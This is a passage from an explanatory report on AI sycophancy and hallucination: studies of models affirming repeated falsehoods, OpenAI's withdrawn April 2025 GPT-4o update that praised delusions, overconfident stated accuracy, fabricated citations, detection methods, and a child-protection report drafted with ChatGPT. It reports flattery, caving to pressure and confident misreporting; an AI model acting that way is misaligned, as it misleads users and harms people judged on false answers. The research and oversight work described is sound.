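In general, if *A* is the share of right answers before the objection, *r* the share of right answers that turn wrong and *p* the share of wrong answers that turn right, the new accuracy is

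*A*′ = *A* − *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × *p*

In the example, *A* is 0.8, *r* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.25. On harder questions, where the model starts at 20% accuracy, the same *r* and *p* would raise accuracy to 36%, because there are more mistakes to correct. The same tendency to give way can therefore look harmful on an easy test and helpful on a hard one.

SycEval separates changes from right to wrong, which it calls "regressive", from changes from wrong to right, which it calls "progressive". But a high progressive rate doesn't prove that a model recognises good corrections. In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, a study of two early models, both apologised and accepted the right answer every time the researchers supplied it after a mistake, as a model that agreed with everything would also have done.

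### Fifty repetitions of a falsehood

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* on 1 September 2026, Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested how language models respond when a user keeps repeating a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "All spiders are venomous to humans". They sent each one to seven models 50 times in a row within a single conversation, which gave 5,000 replies per model. People who did not know which model had written a reply then judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

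The table combines the rates in Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu* with results from a later step, in which the researchers pasted the models' false replies into new conversations. Inc. Russia reports the results of that later step for all seven models.

| Model | Replies that affirmed the falsehood (%) | False replies corrected in a new conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
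| GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.4 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08 | 0 (of four) |

GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. In 34 of its 100 conversations, according to Financial Express, it went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. A user who stopped just after it accepted a false statement would have left with a wrong answer that the next reply might have withdrawn.

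A model's position may shift without deliberate pressure from the user. AIhub describes experiments in which models' positions drifted as an ordinary conversation grew longer. One likely reason is that once a model has agreed with a statement, it continues a conversation in which the assistant already holds that view.

Repetition worked better on obscure subjects. The researchers identified these by the number of Google results. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so models affirmed them about 40% more often than other statements. A claim about Hale would be far more obscure than one about spiders.

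The researchers also tried a series of 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. Most models affirmed fewer falsehoods than under repetition, and GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose to 3.5% and DeepSeek-R1's to 22.2%. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that DeepSeek often replied with sarcasm or satire, which the researchers found hard to classify, so its rate may not mean that it accepted the falsehoods.

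All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. The highest rate, 12.3%, came from GPT-3.5, which few people still use. The newer models among the seven had rates from 3.1% down to 0.08%. The researchers' rule for counting affirmations may also have raised the rates slightly, because it included replies that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood. But most of the statements altered widely known facts, so the newer models' low rates don't show how they would handle 50 repetitions of a claim about a little-known subject, such as a councillor.

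### Who the user is and what they think

A user can influence an answer without objecting to anything. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a common test released by Perez and colleagues. Each prompt describes a user and their opinion, then asks the model to choose between fixed answers on politics, philosophy or research into language processing. The researchers count an answer as sycophantic if it matches the user's opinion. The 300 political prompts in this version describe 141 conservative and 159 liberal users, so a model with one fixed political leaning would match only about half of them.

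In tests by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the finished versions of three small open models agreed with the user 92% to 94% of the time. But most of the test questions have no accepted right answer, so agreeing with the user is usually not a factual error.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. For 32.8% of these questions, at least one wrong opinion from the user made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer. Pushback without any content changed its answer on 38.6%. For two other small models, pushback had less effect than stated opinions. It changed Gemma 2 9B's answer on only 0.8% of questions, so a model can be little affected by one kind of pressure and still change its answers under another.

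On well-known facts, newer commercial models seem to answer correctly whatever the user believes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths. Each question had two versions, one of them from a "convinced believer". All the models rejected every myth in both versions, but their replies to the believer were more complex and harder to read. This result may not extend to the false claim about Hale, because training text contains many rebuttals of vaccine myths but none of that claim.

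A person's expertise can be a good reason to take a claim seriously. To distinguish deference to expertise from mere agreement, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes some prompts in which a professor of the subject insists on an answer and others in which the user offers a guess but admits to being nearly always wrong. A model that followed both equally would be ignoring how reliable the suggestion was.

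### Changes that should not matter

Some changes to a prompt have no bearing on the correct answer but can still change the model's answer. If the model slightly favours the first option in a list, moving Durham to the top makes "Durham" a more likely answer. The order of a list of job candidates could affect its choice in the same way. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work which found that option order changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points even though the meaning stayed the same.

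In their own experiment, Gupta and colleagues changed the position of an instruction about the format of the reply. Tests often tell a model to answer with a single letter so that software can grade it. The researchers put this instruction either in the original question or in the later objection, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, putting it in the question rather than the objection raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave up correct answers by 19.0 percentage points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. For free-form answers, they tested Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen2.5-3B, alongside Qwen3-4B. Llama gave way 5.1 points less often with the instruction in the question, and Qwen3-4B was unaffected.

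The models are small and 36 questions are few, but the opposite effects still matter to anyone comparing models, because a test with one fixed template could make either model look more sycophantic than it is. The number of replies also matters, and Gupta and colleagues drew 20 for each prompt. If a model gives way in 20% of draws, a test that records only its most likely reply would miss this.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Dubois and colleagues in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) compares a neutral request with one that begins "I am completely sure my approach to this is the right one". The second request adds no evidence, but it indicates which answer the user would like.

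### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is post-training. Developers show human raters pairs of replies and train a preference model to predict which reply the raters will choose. They then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published the standard study of the problem in 2023. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants and that both humans and preference models often chose well-written sycophantic replies.

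A small bias in the ratings can be enough to make a model agree with users' mistakes. Suppose raters compare two replies to a resident who believes Hale went to Durham, one that agrees and one that politely says she went to Hull. The raters don't look her up, and 60% (an invented figure) choose the reply that agrees. A common type of preference model would then score that reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Further training then makes such replies more likely, even though no one asked for false ones.

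Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by evaluating three open models after each stage of training. The first test in the table, SycEval, measures how often a model abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions after the user objected. The second measures the share of replies that matched the user's opinion.

| Test and model | After pre-training (%) | After example answers (%) | After preference training (%) | Finished model (%) |
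|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The models were already highly sycophantic before preference training. Counting a third test, of flattering and evasive personal advice, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On the two tests in the table, training on example answers made all three models hold on to correct answers more often, but also match the user's opinions more often. OLMo 3's largest late rise, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check rather than answers that raters like.

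This weakens the claim that raters are the main cause, at least in small models, but raters may still contribute. OpenAI writes that its example answers come from "humans or existing models". If other developers do the same, an older model that learned from human ratings to agree with users could pass that tendency on through the examples it writes. Yang and colleagues' three models have 3 to 8 billion weights, and the training stages may contribute differently in a commercial model.

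### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too agreeable. The company released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained. VentureBeat (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on 27 April the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

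According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. Even so, the case is direct evidence that a developer's choice of rewards can make a commercial model noticeably more agreeable in a single update.

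OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that asks users whether they like the replies can't catch sycophancy, because many users like agreeable replies. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

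OpenAI gave no error rate for the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. It described problems with flattery, anger and impulsive decisions more than false facts, so we can't tell from the episode how much less accurate the model became on factual questions.

### When a model should give way

A model that never changed its answer would also be unreliable. A user who told DeepSeek that Keir Starmer was no longer prime minister would have been right, and the best response would have been to search the web and accept the correction.

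A user's claim can be evidence even if the user provides no document. Suppose the model gives Hull 60%, Durham 30% and Leeds 10%, and residents are three times as likely to say "Durham" when it is true as when it is false (another invented figure). Tripling Durham's share and rescaling gives Durham 56%, Hull 38% and Leeds 6%. Switching to Durham would then be reasonable, although in this case Durham is wrong. If the same resident says "Durham" 49 more times, the probabilities should not change, because the repetitions add no new evidence. If the model had started with 99% for Hull and 1% for Durham, one such claim should leave Hull at about 97%.

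Models follow this pattern only loosely. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models resist wrong suggestions better on questions they usually get right. But it also cites the Sharma study's finding that GPT-4 still switched answers at a stated confidence of 98.9%. If that confidence were accurate, the user's objection would need to be about 90 times as likely if the model was wrong as if it was right to raise the chance that the model was wrong to 50%, and "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence than that. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that suggests a possible explanation. The right answer was already present in the model's internal activity, but later layers of the network overrode it.

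Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers when the evidence justifies it. In the missed-deadline example, the team lead might produce a verified message in which the colleague admits to causing the delay. A model that still called the intent unproven would fail. None of the eight models failed, even when instructed to put accuracy first. However, the evidence in these scenarios is clear, and a resident with a half-remembered conversation would be a harder case.

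A model can also be stubborn by correcting a fact when the user asked about a belief. If a resident writes "I believe Hale went to Durham. What do I believe?", the right answer is Durham, even if that belief is false. A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that language models may not reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs. This matters to a doctor or lawyer who needs an accurate record of what somebody thinks.

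### What reduces the effect

Instructions can help a great deal. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their conversations with a prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy. On four models, they also tried a third prompt, which asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth. They measured side effects in 110 other conversations, where a model's reply failed (labelled "cold" in the table) if it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared about their feelings or choices.

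| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold (%) | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic (%) | GPT-6 Astra, cold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | below 2 | 8.2 | below 1 |
| Accuracy | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |

The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic, but they also gave more cold replies. A colder reply matters little to someone who only wants to know where Hale studied, but it matters more to someone who has just described a frightening diagnosis. The combined prompt avoided most of the added coldness, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules and present it as a sign of what is possible.

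Shorter commands may not work as well. One from *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) begins, "Do not agree with statements solely because they are presented by the user." *SWAY* (2026) reports that its own plain instruction left sycophancy unchanged in some models and increased it in others. Having the models reason through a counterfactual version of the prompt brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most of them. Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against the user's view, leaned further against it, which would introduce new errors when the user is right.

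Developers can also change the training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth of a claim. The models then followed users' wrong opinions less often. The method worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model could not judge, perhaps because training on them would teach it to contradict users by guessing. A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes a later method by Tan and colleagues, which balances examples of good and bad persuasion so that a model learns to accept corrections as well as resist falsehoods. Pulipaka and colleagues still do not consider any training fix established, because models have picked up sycophancy even from carefully filtered data.

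A user who suspects that an argument has influenced the model can start a new conversation and ask the question neutrally. In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, five of the seven models then corrected all or nearly all of their false replies. GPT-3.5 did not, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made too few errors to judge. A new conversation also discards any good evidence the user had supplied, and it can't correct errors the model learned in training. If training has made the model likely to answer Durham, it will probably do so again even without the user's encouragement.

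## Can a wrong answer be caught before anyone acts on it?

If the resident starts a new conversation, asks about Joan Hale again and gets a different university, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Software can automate this check by asking many times and measuring how much the answers vary. Another kind of check uses the model's own confidence in its answer, and a third has a person or a second model compare the answer with a source. All of these checks miss some errors, and most also flag some correct answers.

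### How confident is the model?

The simplest check is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer, as in "Hull, 90% confident". The resident could then look up any answer below 80%. This helps only if the model's stated confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded the stated confidence with the Brier score,

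*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *n* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer stated at 98% adds 0.96 to the sum, while one stated at 60% adds only 0.36. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

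Good calibration alone doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone pick out the errors. Its Brier score would then have been about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better, so its confidence tended to be lower on wrong answers. Wrong answers are easier to flag this way on the test than on a question about Hale, because a quarter of the test questions concern things a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

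*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found stated confidence less useful. Six flagship models answered questions from a set of invented financial documents and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. A reader who checked only the answers rated below 90 would have caught none of its 21 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. Its answers rated 90 or above averaged 94.5, and 94.8% were right. But of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89, only 13 were right.

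This is a small preprint by one author, in which each model answered 41 questions three times. The grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In a harder version of the test, which mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence rating of 80 or above. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. The models were still confident in many of their errors, but the exact share is uncertain.

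A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the internal pattern behind their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. Users of commercial chatbots see neither the internal activity nor the token probabilities, although some developers supply the probabilities to companies that build on their models.

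### Ten answers to one question

Anyone can ask a question several times. The difficulty is to tell different answers from different wordings of one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to do this in *Nature*. The system draws ten answers to the same question, and a language model then sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "She studied at Hull" and "Hale was a student at Hull" do. The semantic entropy is

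*SE* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of the answers in group *k*.

Suppose six answers name Hull, three name Durham and one names Leeds. Then *SE* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30. The operator chooses a threshold above which the system warns the user or declines to answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the question about Hale, which would be a false alarm if the answer on the screen was "Hull".

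Researchers often rate such detectors by their AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer and 0.698 for a method in which the model judged its own answer. The tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old models.

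Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but lacked extensive biographies online. They split each biography into claims, turned each claim into questions and asked GPT-4 those questions several times. The variation in its answers revealed false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

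### Errors that stay the same

Semantic entropy detects guesses because guesses vary. Farquhar and colleagues state that it doesn't help with errors a model has learned consistently from its training data. Suppose the model has learned the Durham mistake and gives it a probability of 95%. All ten answers would name Durham about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), giving an entropy of 0. If nine named Durham and one named Hull, the entropy would be 0.33, still below the threshold of 0.5.

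A single planted page can have the same effect even if the model has learned the right answer. If the system puts a page that names Durham into the prompt and then generates ten answers, that page influences all ten. A new search for each answer would help only if it returned different pages.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls wrong answers that a model keeps repeating "stubborn". In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated the same wrong answer ten times out of ten in about 12% of its hallucinations. No threshold on consistency can catch these errors without also flagging every other answer that the model gives as consistently.

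Rewording the question catches some wrong answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur under any wording. If Hale went to Durham, and a model answers "Hull" to "Which university did Hale attend?" but "Durham" to "Where did Hale study?", the model has the right answer stored. Catching an error that recurs under every wording requires outside evidence.

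### Detectors on newer models

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detectors on four models, including GPT-5.4. The table gives the AUROC of three of the detectors for GPT-5.4 on six of the seven test sets. The middle detector measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups, and the last uses token probabilities.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Similarity without groups | Token probabilities |
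|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a given passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial texts with similar names | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On four of the six sets, semantic entropy was no better than guessing. Across the models, 39% to 99% of the questions that led to a hallucination, depending on the set, scored 0 because all their answers were in a single group.

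The failure probably comes partly from how Pawar and colleagues formed the groups. They grouped answers by a numerical measure of text similarity, whereas Farquhar and colleagues tested whether two answers implied each other. Two readings of a cheque that differ by one digit are very similar as texts, so they can end up in the same group. The readings did vary, because the method without groups used the same similarity figures and reached 0.774 on the cheques. The table therefore doesn't prove that the 2024 method would fail on GPT-5.4 if a language model did the grouping.

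Token probabilities did better on most sets, but they also miss confident errors. Among hallucinations whose answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer, depending on the set. Classifiers that combined both kinds of signal ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need examples from the same field already marked as right or wrong.

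The threshold determines how many false alarms a reviewer has to deal with. Pawar and colleagues measured how many hallucinations each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag between 1% and 15% of correct answers. On the cheques and two other sets, the detectors caught substantially more when the limit rose from 5% to 15%. On the financial texts with similar names, the same change would have given a reviewer three times as many false alarms while catching few additional hallucinations.

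### Checking an answer against its source

A page that contradicts the answer can expose even an error the model makes consistently. If a reply links to Hale's biography, a checker has to establish that the page exists, is about the right Hale, and supports the claim.

Even the first step can be hard to automate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic lookup agreed with human judgements on only 46% of a hand-checked sample of citations. A work that the lookup can't find may be invented or may be missing from the databases, so the researchers had a language model with web search recheck the 31,980 citations that the lookup had marked as fabricated or unverifiable.

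Language models may not be reliable at checking references either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also flagged 44 of the 50 valid ones. In a list with only five invalid references out of 100, the same rates would produce five correct warnings and about 84 false alarms.

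Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, writes that database lookups can catch most invented cases, and that the harder problem is a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim. When Verma altered the page numbers in real citations, the models that missed the change had accepted a citation because its topic matched. When told to check the cited page, the models caught more errors but raised more false alarms. A matching topic could also let through the reply that gave Durham as Hale's university and linked to her biography, since the biography mentions Durham as the place where her husband studied.

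*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted by the researchers. The best model had an F1 score of 68.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of warnings that are justified. If the two shares were equal, the checker would miss about 31% of the errors, and about 31% of its warnings would be false alarms. Misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect.

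These rates are much worse than those Oumi reported for its own grader. But that grader already had the linked passage, while a citation checker often has to find it first.

Checking an answer with another company's model gives some protection, but less than an independent second opinion would. In Sánchez's test, the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after the provisional regrading (0 means no relationship). Models that learned from the same web pages could easily share the Durham mistake.

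### How often people open the links

Human oversight, which some laws require, works only if the person notices the error. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one. Google objected that the searches were not representative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google may also show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading, which would explain part of the difference.

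Students told to judge whether chatbot answers were accurate rarely opened the sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, but only about 12% of the time. The study included too few people to show how the general public behaves.

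*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people received six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never consulted one. Participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, and those who generally trusted chatbots checked less. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

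Visiting ordinary websites didn't measurably improve users' accuracy. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which websites conflict and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error, so a user who searched could find the same error again. Users were more accurate overall when they consulted another AI tool, but mainly on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. When the first chatbot was wrong, consulting a second one made no clear difference.

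### What makes people accept or question an answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant links chosen at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

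A friendly tone had a similar effect in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Half of the participants used a chatbot that began its answers with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral chatbot. The effect on right answers was almost as large, though just short of statistical significance, so a warm tone probably increases agreement in general.

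The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment that matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy, which suggests that confident wording had misled some users.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who saw only the most relevant passages did about as well as those who had the whole document, and worked faster. Those who saw another AI's explanation of whether the answer was supported also worked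 quickly, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes. A product could therefore help the resident most by showing the sentence about Hull next to the answer.

General warnings do little to reduce people's reliance on a model's answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better in three kinds of task. By that logic, a note that the model is often wrong about local politicians would help the resident more than a reminder that it can be wrong.

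### Which check suits which error

The entries in this table are inferences from how the checks work and from the experiments above, not measured success rates.

| Check | The model doesn't know | Its knowledge is outdated | It relied on a false source | The user pressed for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Helps with some models; others state high confidence regardless | Weak, because the old answer was once well supported | Weak, because the source supports the answer | Unreliable, because the user's view may also raise the stated confidence |
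| Token probabilities | Often helps, but misses confident guesses | Weak | Weak | Weak once the model has agreed |
| Repeated answers | Often helps, because guesses vary | Misses an old answer that the model repeats | Misses a falsehood that the model repeats | Helps only in new conversations with neutral wording |
| Second model | Helps if it knows the fact or can search | Helps if it has newer information | Fails if it learned from or reads the same source | Helps if it doesn't see the conversation |
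| Person who reads a source | Helps if a page has the answer | Helps if the page is recent | Needs a second source that didn't copy the first | Helps if the person will accept a contradiction |

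## What goes wrong when these answers feed decisions about people?

Suppose Joan Hale applies to join the board of a housing charity, and its manager asks a chatbot whether anything in her past should worry the board. The chatbot replies that Joan Hale lost her professional licence, but that was a different Joan Hale, a dentist who trained in Leeds. The manager chooses somebody else and sends Hale a rejection letter that doesn't mention the search.

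Questions about private people combine several causes of error. Few texts mention such a person, so a model has little to learn from, and there may be nothing to contradict a mistake. Many people share a name. Jobs change and courts overturn convictions, while the old pages stay online. Hale never sees the answer, so she can't correct a mistake she would spot at once.

The manager is unlikely to find out either. Somebody who gets a wrong answer about their own pension may notice when the money doesn't arrive, but a manager doesn't see a rejected applicant again. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that an unsuitable applicant who gets through early screening takes up an interview slot, whereas a good applicant who is turned down is lost for good.

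### A hypothetical check of 1,000 candidates

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses an AI tool to check 1,000 candidates for a relevant record, such as a fraud conviction. Ten have one, and the tool identifies nine of them. It also wrongly attributes a record to 3% of the other 990, or about 30 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a record | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Has no record | 30 | 960 | 990 |
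| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 969 of the 1,000 candidates. But 30 of the 39 people it flags, or 77%, are innocent. In general, if *b* is the share of candidates with a record, *s* the share of those whom the tool finds and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, then

innocent share of those flagged = (1 − *b*)*f*/((1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If half the candidates had a record, the same tool would correctly flag 450 of them and wrongly flag 15 other people, so only 3% of those flagged would be innocent. A seller who tested the tool on such a balanced sample could honestly report that 97% of its warnings were right. If only ten in 1,000 candidates had a record, the tool would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of innocent candidates for most of its warnings to be right.

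A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If someone checks each flag against the court's own record and the candidate's date of birth, and this clears 27 of the 30 innocent people, three of the 12 people still flagged are innocent. Running the tool again would probably clear far fewer. If the tool confused Hale with the dentist because they share a name, it will find the same page again.

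An employer with 1,000 applicants for a few jobs also has little reason to check, because it can reject all 39 flagged applicants and still have plenty of others to choose from.

### A report to a children's court

In December 2023, the department that runs child protection in the Australian state of Victoria told the state's privacy regulator that a worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The case is set out in OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). (OVIC is the regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner.)

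The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders, and the report was meant to help it decide what should happen next. The report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents, who had provided "age-appropriate toys".

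The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into full paragraphs. OVIC concluded that they had typed in details of the case, including names, which the worker denied. The error was therefore closer to misreading those details than to inventing a fact. Toys are usually a good sign in a paragraph about a family's strengths, so a favourable sentence about them is a likely continuation.

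The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. A lawyer for the department noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment about a week after it went to the court, on the day of a further hearing. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the errors did not change the department's or the court's decisions about the child.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. None appeared to have affected the assessment of risk as seriously. The figure of 100 is rough, because the signs included American spelling and unusually sophisticated language, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor work by the unit. The department could not resolve this from its logs, which showed that almost 900 employees, about 13% of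 the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months, but not what anyone had typed or what ChatGPT had generated.

OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. It found that the department had given ordinary staff no specific rules or training on such tools before the incident.

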